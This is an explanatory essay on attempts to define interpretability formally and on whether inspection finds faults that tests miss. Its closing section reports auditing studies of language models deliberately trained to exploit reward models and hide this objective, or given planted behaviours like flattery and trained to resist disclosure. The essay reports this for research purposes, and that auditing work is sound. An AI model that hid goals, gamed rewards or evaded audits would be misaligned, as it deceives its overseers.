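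The length of an explanation depends on the language used, and therefore on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues split this length between a description of the model's parts and how they connect, whose length a computer can calculate, and a description of how those parts relate to ideas the reader already has. Merging ten familiar parts into three unfamiliar ones might shorten the first description but lengthen the second. Shortening the first improves the explanation only if the second grows by no more than the first shrinks.

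Nobody has a general way to measure the second quantity, so researchers mostly reduce the first and hope that the second falls too. They have some reason to hope, because the regularities a model uses to do a task well may often be the ones people use to understand the task. Gauderis and colleagues treat this as a conjecture and don't rely on it in their proofs. They also note that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of people.

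It is also unclear what the description should describe. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), sparse autoencoders and similar methods look for short descriptions of a network's activity, while its own method looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter for a given input. The paper treats its measure as a proxy, because researchers want to understand the computation that turns one layer's activity into the next layer's. A short list of the parameters in use isn't necessarily a short account of that computation.

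### Short proofs

A description can sound right without being useful for anything. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test understanding by what it allows someone to prove. Their theorems have the form

average score of the model ≥ b

where the average covers all possible inputs and b is a guaranteed minimum. Anyone can prove such a theorem without understanding the model by running it on every input, but this usually takes far too long. A person who understands the model should be able to reach a good bound with a much shorter proof.

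For example, someone might want to prove that a linear score never labels an asthma patient high-risk. On the pneumonia card, they could check all four kinds of asthma patient, or calculate the highest score such a patient can get, 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is below the threshold. With 46 yes-or-no variables, there would be about 35 trillion kinds of asthma patient, but one sum would still be enough for anyone who knew that the model adds up points.

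Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and to copy whatever they attended to. The researchers could check all 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could compare the accuracy guaranteed by the shorter proofs with the true accuracy.

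| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the way the network divides into parts | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of the number | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. It works because the network is sure to get an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, each containing at most three different numbers. The shortest proof replaces the network with a simplified version and assumes the worst about everything left out. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be better when the simplification described the network more faithfully.

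A good bound therefore requires an explanation that is both short and faithful to the network, so a convincing but false one won't produce it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the same idea to crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and look for features across several layers. It calculates how much error enters the proof when several features share a neuron, and uses this to measure how strongly the features interact.

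Such proofs may not be feasible for large models, though. Every part of a network contains small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. In practice they mostly cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. This problem made some of the guarantees useless even in their small networks.

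A computer can check the proof, so the definition assumes nothing about a human reader, and a short proof could still be unreadable. The definition also requires an exact statement of what counts as good performance. A compact proof that the pneumonia network accurately predicts the old hospital records would not have revealed the problem with asthma.

### Interventions on matching parts

Causal abstraction defines when a simple algorithm is a true account of a network's steps. Gauderis and colleagues attribute the framework to Geiger and colleagues, who match parts of the network to variables in the algorithm. The match must survive interventions. Someone who changes a part of the network and translates the result should get the same answer as someone who makes the matching change in the algorithm:

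translate(network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

Suppose a researcher is studying the imaginary network with ten thousand parameters that gives the same outputs as the card. She suspects that it first computes whether the patient is "fragile", meaning over 65 with low blood pressure, and then labels fragile patients without asthma high-risk. She thinks a particular group of units stores the result of the first step.

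To test this, she runs the network on the 72-year-old, who is fragile but has asthma, and saves the activity of those units. She then runs it on a 50-year-old with low blood pressure and no asthma, and replaces the same units' activity with the saved activity. Neither patient is high-risk, but the swap gives the algorithm a fragile patient without asthma, so it predicts "high-risk". If the network's output also changes to "high-risk", she has good evidence that the units do what she thought. If it doesn't, her account is wrong or she has picked the wrong units.

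This tests steps better than Pan and Zhang's comparison of intermediate results, because a unit can have the right value without affecting anything. However, Gauderis and colleagues point out that the researcher must already have an algorithm in mind and know where in the network to look for it. The result also depends on which translations the researcher allows, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit if there are no restrictions. The framework also assumes that the reader understands the algorithm, but doesn't require the algorithm to be simple.

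### Translating and reasoning as the person does

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a definition with a similar equation that compares a model with a person. Let m be the model, h the person's own way of reasoning, and τ (tau) a translation from the model's terms into hers. The model is interpretable to her if, for every input x,

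τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, the model runs first and she translates its output. On the right, she translates the input and works out the answer herself. If both routes always give the same answer, the model has what Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance.

Their example is a model that processes pictures of the digits 0 and 1, some of them red. It has two yes-or-no inputs, X₁ and X₂, and one output, Y. At first, nobody knows what these three variables mean.

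| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A black 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A black 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose X₁ translates to "it is a one", X₂ to "it is red" and Y to "it is even". For the black 0, the model outputs 1, which means "even". The person translates the inputs as "not a one, not red", concludes that the digit is zero and also answers "even". The two routes lead to the same answer for the other two pictures as well, so the model is interpretable to her. If both values of X₁ translated to "it is a one", she would call the black 0 odd, while the model's output would still mean "even".

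The definition expresses as an equation Kim and colleagues' requirement that a user can predict a method's results. It makes interpretability relative to a person and allows it to be partial, since the routes may agree on only some inputs. It also shares a weakness with Pan and Zhang's definition. For the 72-year-old, the pneumonia card fails if h is a doctor's own judgment of the patient, but passes if h is the doctor's account of how the card works.

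Checking the equation on training examples doesn't guarantee that it holds elsewhere, and checking every possible input becomes impossible as the number of pixels grows. A picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 100 binary inputs, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion pictures per second would need about 40 trillion years, and each extra pixel would double that time.

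Barbiero and colleagues need fewer checks because they test concepts instead of pixels. If the output depends only on whether the picture has each of two concepts, such as "one" and "red", there are four combinations to check, and each check covers every picture with that combination. They prove that such a shortcut exists only if a small set of concepts keeps all the information relevant to the task and the translation preserves what the concepts mean.

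These are strong conditions. To be certain that the model's "red" matches the person's for every picture, someone would again have to check all 2¹⁰⁰ pictures or find another argument. The method makes it easy to check how the model gets from concepts to an output, but people must still assume that the step from pixels to concepts is right or check it on samples.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

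Barbiero and several of the same co-authors developed the idea further in 2026. *The Standard Interpretable Model* is a recipe for definitions. Someone states what a particular reader needs, turns each need into a property that must stay the same when something else changes, and then builds a model with those properties. The reader in the main example has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring how far each concept applies, and limited time. Such a reader leads to three premises:

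- **The model and the reader mean the same thing by each concept.** If a change to an object raises the reader's score for "large", it must raise the model's score too. The size of the increase doesn't matter.
- **The output depends only on the concepts.** If two inputs have the same concept scores, f must give them the same output.
- **The model combines the concepts in a way the reader can handle.** For a reader who can handle straight lines, f must satisfy f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for each concept score c.

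The last equation holds for f(c) = 2c; for example, both sides are 2 when c = 1 and δ = 1. It fails for f(c) = c², where the left side is 1 and the right side is 2 at the same values. A different reader would need a different equation or different premises.

The pneumonia card's points total meets all three premises if a doctor uses "low blood pressure" in the same sense as the card. Barbiero and colleagues also used the premises to test existing models. Three models that handle both pictures and text all failed to correctly rank a series of increasingly red images. Two of them could change their answer when the same pair of images appeared in the opposite order. Another test measured how much a language model's output depended on its written reasoning, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The scores were consistently above 0.8, which fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning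 can leave out much of what produces an answer.

The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The claim needs some explanation, because the premises do restrict a model. Concepts calculated from an input can't contain more information than the input, and a reader's limited ways of combining them may lose more. Barbiero and colleagues get around this by adding a second component, the residual, that can use anything in the input:

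f(x) = F(concepts of x) + r(x)

F is the interpretable part and r is the residual. Two rules keep them separate. Training r must not affect what F learns, so that switching r off leaves exactly the model that training F alone would have produced. Changing a concept must also change the full model's output by the same amount as it changes F's.

They tested the idea on small language models trained on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the design that followed both rules had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable ones. Switching off its residual raised its perplexity to roughly the level of the concepts-only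 model.

The abstract overstates this result by describing it as matching an ordinary model without compromising on interpretability. The model closes most of the gap but not all of it, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the part that doesn't have to use concepts. The full model also breaks the second premise whenever two inputs have the same concepts but different residuals, so a reader who knows every concept score still can't tell what the model will write next.

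The design does let a person use the concepts to steer the model, even though they don't explain most of its accuracy. When the researchers turned on a group of related concepts, the matching words were more than twice as probable as when they turned the group off. The increase was about the same in the concepts-only model. The effect of a concept was the same with the residual on or off, and about twice as large as in a model whose residual followed neither rule.

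### What the definitions make of one network

The formal definitions conflict over whether the imaginary network with ten thousand parameters is interpretable, as much as the verbal ones did. The definitions under which it qualifies outright depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, so they can't distinguish it from the card. Under definitions that depend on its internal workings, the network either fails to qualify or qualifies only after someone finds an account of its parts.

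| Proposal | What stands in for the reader | Is the network interpretable? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on size | A number the engineer chooses | No, if the limit is on parameters |
| δ-interpretability, outputs only | A second system | Yes, to a nurse who has memorised the rule |
| δ-interpretability, with intermediate results | A second system | Almost certainly not |
| Computational complexity | A computer's running time | No verdict on a single network |
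| Description length | A language of human terms | Only if its parts have a short description |
| Compact proofs | A proof checker | No clear verdict, since running all eight cases is already a short proof |
| Causal abstraction | An algorithm the reader knows | Only if interventions on its units have the predicted effects |
| Inference equivariance | The person's own reasoning, as a function | Yes, to a nurse who reasons by the memorised rule |
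| Standard Interpretable Model | A vocabulary and a set of manageable functions | Yes, if the card is, since both compute the same function of the same concepts |

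## Why no formal definition has been accepted

Most research on interpretability is done without a formal definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues quantified this in a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They searched the abstracts of papers from ICML and two similar conferences in 2023 and 2024 for words such as "interpretable" and "explainability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the 617 papers mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed to do.

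About 77% of the papers proposed a new method. Only 11% claimed to contain a mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability, and the same share included a user study. Roughly 20% emphasised theory, but mostly on side issues. In a smaller check of papers from 2025, 3.6% of those at a language-processing conference and none at a computer-vision conference claimed to contain such a definition.

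To test the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and their answers matched the model's on 22 (88%). Probably only one or two of these questions were about definitions, so the test is a weak check on the 11% figure. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in nine, the figure would be 11% even if no paper contained a definition. But definitions could be common only if the model missed most of them.

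Their survey of practitioners drew 43 replies. They excluded nine from people who had used only models simple enough to need no separate explanation. The other 34 respondents, mostly academics, named 40 different methods. About half had picked a method because it was easy to implement, nearly as many because it was popular, and 29.4% because it was backed by rigorous research. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that without an accepted definition, someone choosing among 40 methods has no agreed way to compare them.

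### One word for several purposes

Interpretability may lack an agreed formal definition partly because people want different things from an interpretable model. Lipton sorted the motives he found in the literature into five groups: trust, causal hypotheses, transfer to new conditions, useful information, and fair decisions.

Even trust has several senses. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a good enough test score provides that confidence without interpretability. If it means feeling at ease, only a psychologist could measure it. Lipton also considers a third sense, in which people can safely hand control to the model because it makes mistakes only where they would too. The table uses this third sense and shows each purpose applied to the pneumonia card.

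| Purpose | What a formula might measure | How the card does |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the model errs only where people err | Badly, since doctors know that asthma is dangerous |
| Causal hypotheses | Whether its patterns suggest causes worth testing | Unevenly: the minus 2 suggests that asthma protects people, but a careful reader may discover the effect of treatment |
| Transfer | Whether a reader can tell where it will stop working | Well, if the minus 2 makes her suspicious |
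| Useful information | Whether people decide better with it | Unknown without an experiment |
| Fair decisions | Whether people can detect and contest unfair treatment | Partly: a patient can dispute her points, but the weights don't show whether the card works equally well for men and women |

Gambhir and colleagues, who approach the question from physics, think that fully understanding a model's structure also depends on whether outsiders can query it, whether its makers have released the parameters and code, how well they have documented the training, and whether someone could repeat it. By this standard, a secret copy of the card is less interpretable than a published one, although the arithmetic is the same.

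In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt call interpretability a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that has many meanings. They warn that researchers can seem to be discussing the same concept in their papers when they mean different ones.

People want interpretability for different purposes, which explains why no single formula has satisfied everyone, but it doesn't show that such a formula is impossible. Gamblers, insurers and physicists use probability for different purposes and still share one set of axioms. The most obvious thing the uses of interpretability share is that a person comes to understand something, so a formula would need to represent that person.

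### An unspecified reader

Formal proposals that include a reader leave part of the definition unspecified. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, represent the reader by the kinds of model she can reason with, such as linear models or models with few variables, and take these properties as given. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) leaves the choice to experts in each industry, who write a list of requirements. A model is interpretable only if it meets all of them. Actuaries and doctors could write different lists, so the same model might pass in one field and fail in the other.

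A formal definition of interpretability could depend on the reader, just as speed is defined relative to a reference point. But physicists can measure how a train moves relative to the track, whereas nobody has a reliable way to measure how a reader such as a nurse reasons and express it as a function. Researchers could test how many rules she can follow in a minute, but the result would change with practice, tiredness and the wording of the rules. For now, somebody has to judge how she reasons, and two careful people could judge differently.

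### Explanation and understanding

Most of the verbal definitions depend on the words "explain" and "understand", and philosophers don't agree on what either means. Erasmus and colleagues describe four influential accounts of scientific explanation:

- **Deductive-nomological.** An explanation derives the event from a law and some facts. A steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close.
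- **Inductive-statistical.** The law only makes the event more probable. A mutated *BRCA1* gene raises the probability of breast cancer, and this helps explain why a patient with the mutation has the disease.
- **Causal-mechanical.** An explanation traces physical processes and the points where they interact. Noise-cancelling works because two sound waves with opposite phases interfere.
- **New mechanist.** An explanation lists the parts and activities that regularly produce something, as a textbook diagram does for the way cells make proteins.

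Erasmus and colleagues argue that all four accounts apply to neural networks, and that none limits how long an explanation can be. Replacing one law in a derivation with a hundred smaller laws that together imply it would make the derivation harder to follow but no less valid.

"What Is Interpretability?" defines interpretation as moving from one explanation to a more understandable one. Interpretation can be total or partial, global or local, and approximative or isomorphic. A LIME explanation of one patient's score would presumably be local and approximative.

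If they are right, a formal definition can't be based on whether an explanation exists, because every network has one. It would have to measure how much more understandable one explanation is than another. Other philosophers don't accept that premise. Erasmus and colleagues report that Páez considers traditional explanations of opaque systems impossible and prefers to aim directly at understanding. For Woodward, a successful explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. A complete list of a network's multiplications might therefore count as an explanation for one philosopher but not another.

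"Understanding" is no easier to define. Nguyen (2026) describes several views of it in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, when discussing whether AI systems understand anything. Behaviourists look only at what a system can do, functionalists also look at how its internal states are organised, and others require a connection to perception or action. The same disagreement arises over human readers, such as the nurse who has memorised which patients the pneumonia card labels high-risk. A behaviourist could say that she understands the card, while a functionalist might want to know whether she adds up points. Forward simulation can't settle this, since she would predict the card's labels correctly either way.

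A formal definition of interpretability could win acceptance by being useful, even if people still disagreed about what interpretability is. Mathematicians were calculating probabilities long before anyone agreed on what a probability is. But a useful definition has to exclude some models, and some of the most general proposals exclude almost none.

### Definitions that every model satisfies

Barbiero and colleagues (2025) define a model as interpretable if its answers and the reader's agree under some translation. They point out that any function meets this condition in principle, because someone can always find a translation and a way of reasoning that match it. For example, the imaginary network with ten thousand parameters meets it if the translation changes nothing and the "reader" reasons by doing the network's own arithmetic, because the two will then agree on every patient.

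No nurse reasons like that. Barbiero and colleagues reply that interpretability is relative to a user, so a function that is interpretable in principle may still be too hard for many people to understand. This is reasonable, but it means that whether a function counts as interpretable depends almost entirely on how the user is described.

Causal abstraction looked safer, because it requires a network and an algorithm to respond in matching ways when someone intervenes on them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this isn't enough if the translation between them can take any form. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, as long as

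- someone could in principle list all the possible inputs, as with texts,
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer,
- in every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output, and
- the network is big enough to match the algorithm's parts in the right order.

Roughly speaking, the translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the imaginary network computes whether a patient is "fragile", meaning over 65 with low blood pressure. Each of the eight kinds of patient produces a different pattern of activity, so the translation can be a lookup table that labels two of the patterns "fragile" and the other six "not fragile". When she changes a patient to "fragile", the translation can always supply a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The test succeeds even if the network never computes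 fragility.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such translations. In one task, a language model is given a sentence saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to complete it with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough translation, the algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights. It also fitted two small trained models that can't do the task, though less well.

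With no restriction on the translation, "every neural network implements every algorithm", as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) puts it. The obvious remedy is to restrict the translation. When the researchers allowed only linear translations, the fit came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But the definition then assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

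The result undermines the definition more than it undermines everyday research. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Simpler translations also became enough for a good fit as training went on, so a researcher who reported the translation's complexity could still tell a trained network from a random one. But researchers have no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow. They argued over the same question for probes, the classifiers that read information from a network's activity, and never settled it.

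### Many explanations for one network

A definition that refers to "the" explanation of a model assumes that there is only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR, using different intermediate steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

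The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 circuits inside it that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. There were on average 535.8 consistent ways to label a circuit's units as logical steps, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 different matches. Most of these labelings and matches contradict one another.

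Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and then "A B C" should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using tokens that were rare or common in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest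 model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This suggests that many circuits that look like alternatives are versions of one computation.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits identified for one behaviour changed with analytic choices that a researcher could reasonably defend, and that these circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The problem therefore isn't confined to toy networks, but its size seems to vary from case to case.

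Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept any explanation that works. But choosing the simplest explanation won't necessarily help someone who wants the true one, because having one more part than its rival doesn't make an explanation wrong.

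When several algorithms fit the same model, the effect on a formal definition depends on its wording. A definition that requires only that some simple algorithm fit the model still works, since extra algorithms make it easier to satisfy, though this brings back the risk that everything will satisfy it. A definition that requires a person to know which algorithm the model runs has a more serious problem, because there may be no fact about which one it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes restricting the kinds of explanation allowed when the evidence is too weak to choose between them, and using more targeted interventions when the network contains several pathways that each produce the behaviour.

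### Proxy measures that drift

Researchers could avoid these difficulties by agreeing on something easy to measure, such as the number of rules, but this measure may stop tracking understanding once engineers optimise it. For example, a training program limited to five rules can produce five rules with forty conditions each. Barbiero and colleagues accept that such constraints may sometimes capture parts of the informal definitions.

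Small changes to a measure can also greatly change the scores it produces. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways to score a circuit. One keeps every outgoing connection from any component that sends a signal within the circuit, and the other keeps only the connections that the search selected. The first raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that researchers can inflate two common measures of faithfulness without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

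Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation method can pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others. They recommend treating the usefulness of each measure as a hypothesis. For example, researchers who think shorter explanations help engineers find bugs should test this with engineers before using length as a score. Such tests would make proxies much more trustworthy, but each proxy would be valid only for the task on which researchers had tested it.

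### What formulas did for privacy and fairness

Privacy and fairness are everyday ideas too, and computer scientists have given both of them formulas. The best-known one for privacy is differential privacy, which dates from 2006. It applies to a procedure M that publishes something about a database. For any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs, the procedure must satisfy

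P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here ε (epsilon) is a number that limits how much one person's record can affect what gets published.

For example, suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its staff have asthma. Each person tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with asthma says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it does so with probability 1/4. Each answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If 30% of the staff say "yes", the hospital can still estimate that 10% have asthma, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30.

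This definition allows engineers to prove that a system protects people and add up the privacy lost over several publications. It doesn't specify how small ε should be. It also permits conclusions about groups. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part, and people can disagree about whether this invades the smokers' privacy.

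Differential privacy can be defined without describing the attacker, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. A definition of interpretability has to take the reader into account, because no explanation of a complicated model will be clear to everyone.

Fairness is a closer comparison, since it has several formulas that conflict. One requires a lender to approve different groups at equal rates, while another requires equal rates only among the people who would repay. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 20 of 100 in another. A bank that predicted this perfectly and approved exactly those people would meet the second requirement but not the first, because its approval rates would be 50% and 20%. To equalise the overall rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't.

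The formulas made such conflicts easy to prove and let anyone with the data check a bank's decisions, but they didn't settle which formula, if any, captures fairness. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that researchers named simple equations after complex legal doctrines such as "disparate impact". They think this confused researchers and misled policymakers about how easily engineers can build ethics into a model. A formula named "interpretability" could do similar harm if a company used a good score as proof that its customers understood its decisions.

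### Whether to keep looking

Kevin Murphy takes the most pessimistic view. In his 2023 machine-learning textbook, as quoted by Barbiero and colleagues, he writes that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". The best argument for this combines two of the problems above. A formula that specifies the reader isn't universal, because other readers can follow other models, but almost any model can satisfy a formula that leaves the reader open. Given a collection of some 70 definitions of intelligence, Nguyen similarly thinks it unrealistic to expect a universal one, and lists commonly accepted features instead.

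Interpretability may still get an accepted formal definition. Calculation by following rules had no formal definition until the 1930s. Mathematicians then proposed several very different definitions, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and this convinced most people that they had found the right concept. The proposed definitions of interpretability have not converged so far, since they disagree even about one small network, but most of them are only a few years old.

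Barbiero and colleagues think interpretability can be defined if the definition is relative to a stated reader. In their 2026 position paper, they hypothesise that four properties are enough. The first is the test from their 2025 paper, which is whether the reader can predict the model's outputs. The other three resemble the premises of the Standard Interpretable Model: the model keeps only the information the task requires, its concepts mean the same as the reader's, and it is of a type the reader can reason about.

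The requirements about concepts and types of model address the triviality problem. Under these requirements, a translation can't change the meaning of "red" whenever convenient, and ten thousand multiplications can't count as a nurse's reasoning. Researchers can also test each property separately to see which a model lacks.

Methods such as LIME and SHAP don't meet this definition, because they work with the original inputs and don't guarantee a smaller set of variables that keeps what matters. Accepting it would therefore exclude a type of method that 70.6% of practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used. Someone also has to describe the reader before the definition can be applied. Insurance experts may be able to describe their colleagues, but it is harder to describe a patient who wants to know why the hospital sent her home.

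Others doubt that a general definition is worth the effort. Krishnan sees interpretability as only one way to solve problems such as discrimination, and considers the search for a definition misguided. Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but reply that it is no reason to stop defining terms that people keep confusing.

A more constructive version of this view is that every claim should come with its own test. Researchers can test a painkiller without defining health because they say in advance what they will measure. This can work for models too. For example, anyone who can run a model can check a counterfactual explanation by making the suggested change and seeing whether the output changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that the problem statement needn't be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the researchers are explaining and to whom. A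 claim that specific already defines interpretability relative to a reader, but only for one use.

Results from separate tests are hard to combine. If one method helps doctors catch errors and another helps students predict outputs, a bank can't use those results to decide which method to buy. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to name their tests, but they still list a formal definition of explanation as the field's "holy grail". They think one is unlikely to emerge by itself as people try out methods, even though theories of deep learning have followed practice. Engineers could see from test scores that deep learning was improving, they argue, but explainability has no comparably clear measure of progress.

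## Whether interpretability finds what tests miss

If people want interpretability because test scores can hide serious faults, looking inside a model or at explanations of its outputs should reveal some of those faults. It revealed the asthma rule, but one case can't show how often inspection finds such faults, or whether a better test would have worked as well. Researchers have studied the question by planting a fault in a model and counting how many people or programs find it.

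### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2016. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

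Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including two mistakes: a husky in snow labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that mattered most to the prediction, and answered again. Before the explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and 3 trusted the classifier.

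This is a large change, but the experiment's design favours the explanations. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so a few students may have found the answer just by thinking for longer. Reliance on snow is also an easy fault for LIME to show, because snow fills a patch of the picture and LIME's explanations are made of patches. They would have helped much less if the wolf photographs had instead all been slightly darker.

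A second experiment compared explanations with a test score. It used the messages about atheism and Christianity from which a classifier had learned to rely on words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the suspect words by hand, trained another version of the classifier, and tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
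|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained after removing suspect words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

An engineer who relied on the held-out messages would choose the worse classifier. People recruited online, without expertise in machine learning, looked at explanations of a few messages from each classifier and were good at choosing the better one. Others marked words in the explanations that they thought the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds, with each round taking a participant 3.6 minutes on average, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen.

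But a better test also revealed the fault. The researchers knew which classifier was better because they had tested both on the web pages. The explanations helped people who didn't have that test, and they also seem to show something that a list of mistakes doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many errors on the same messages and didn't notice the problem.

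### A hidden objective

A fault in a language model can be much harder to describe than "it looks at the snow". In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Four teams with different access to the model then tried to identify the objective behind these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

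The exercise shows that people can find an objective that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of their access from that of their skill. It is also unclear how well the result would carry over to a real investigation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic notes that interpretability tools helped auditors of this model by leading them from its odd habits to the training data responsible. In practice, such data might be extremely rare, or the habits might not come from any specific data.

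Anthropic therefore tried a natural language autoencoder, a tool that might reveal the objective without the training data. It consists of two modified copies of a language model. The first turns some of the original model's internal activity into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. Auditors who had this tool but not the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

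That is at least a fourfold improvement, although the auditors still failed in most attempts. The texts can also include false details, even when they carry enough information to rebuild the activity. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the original conversation. Anthropic looks for themes that recur in many texts and tries to confirm them by other methods.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model that outsiders can study, built from an openly available one. Several simple methods that used only the model's outputs failed to reveal its objective. A sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active when the model showed its odd habits. However, the feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew the objective when they picked it out. They were unsure whether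 it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

### When outside methods do better

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison across 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests in discussions of policy. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An automated investigator, run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

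The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied inputs and returned the responses for the investigator to read, without looking inside the model being investigated. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, worked similarly. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than all three, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

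Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit. On models trained more thoroughly against disclosure, they were on average slightly worse than conversation alone. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

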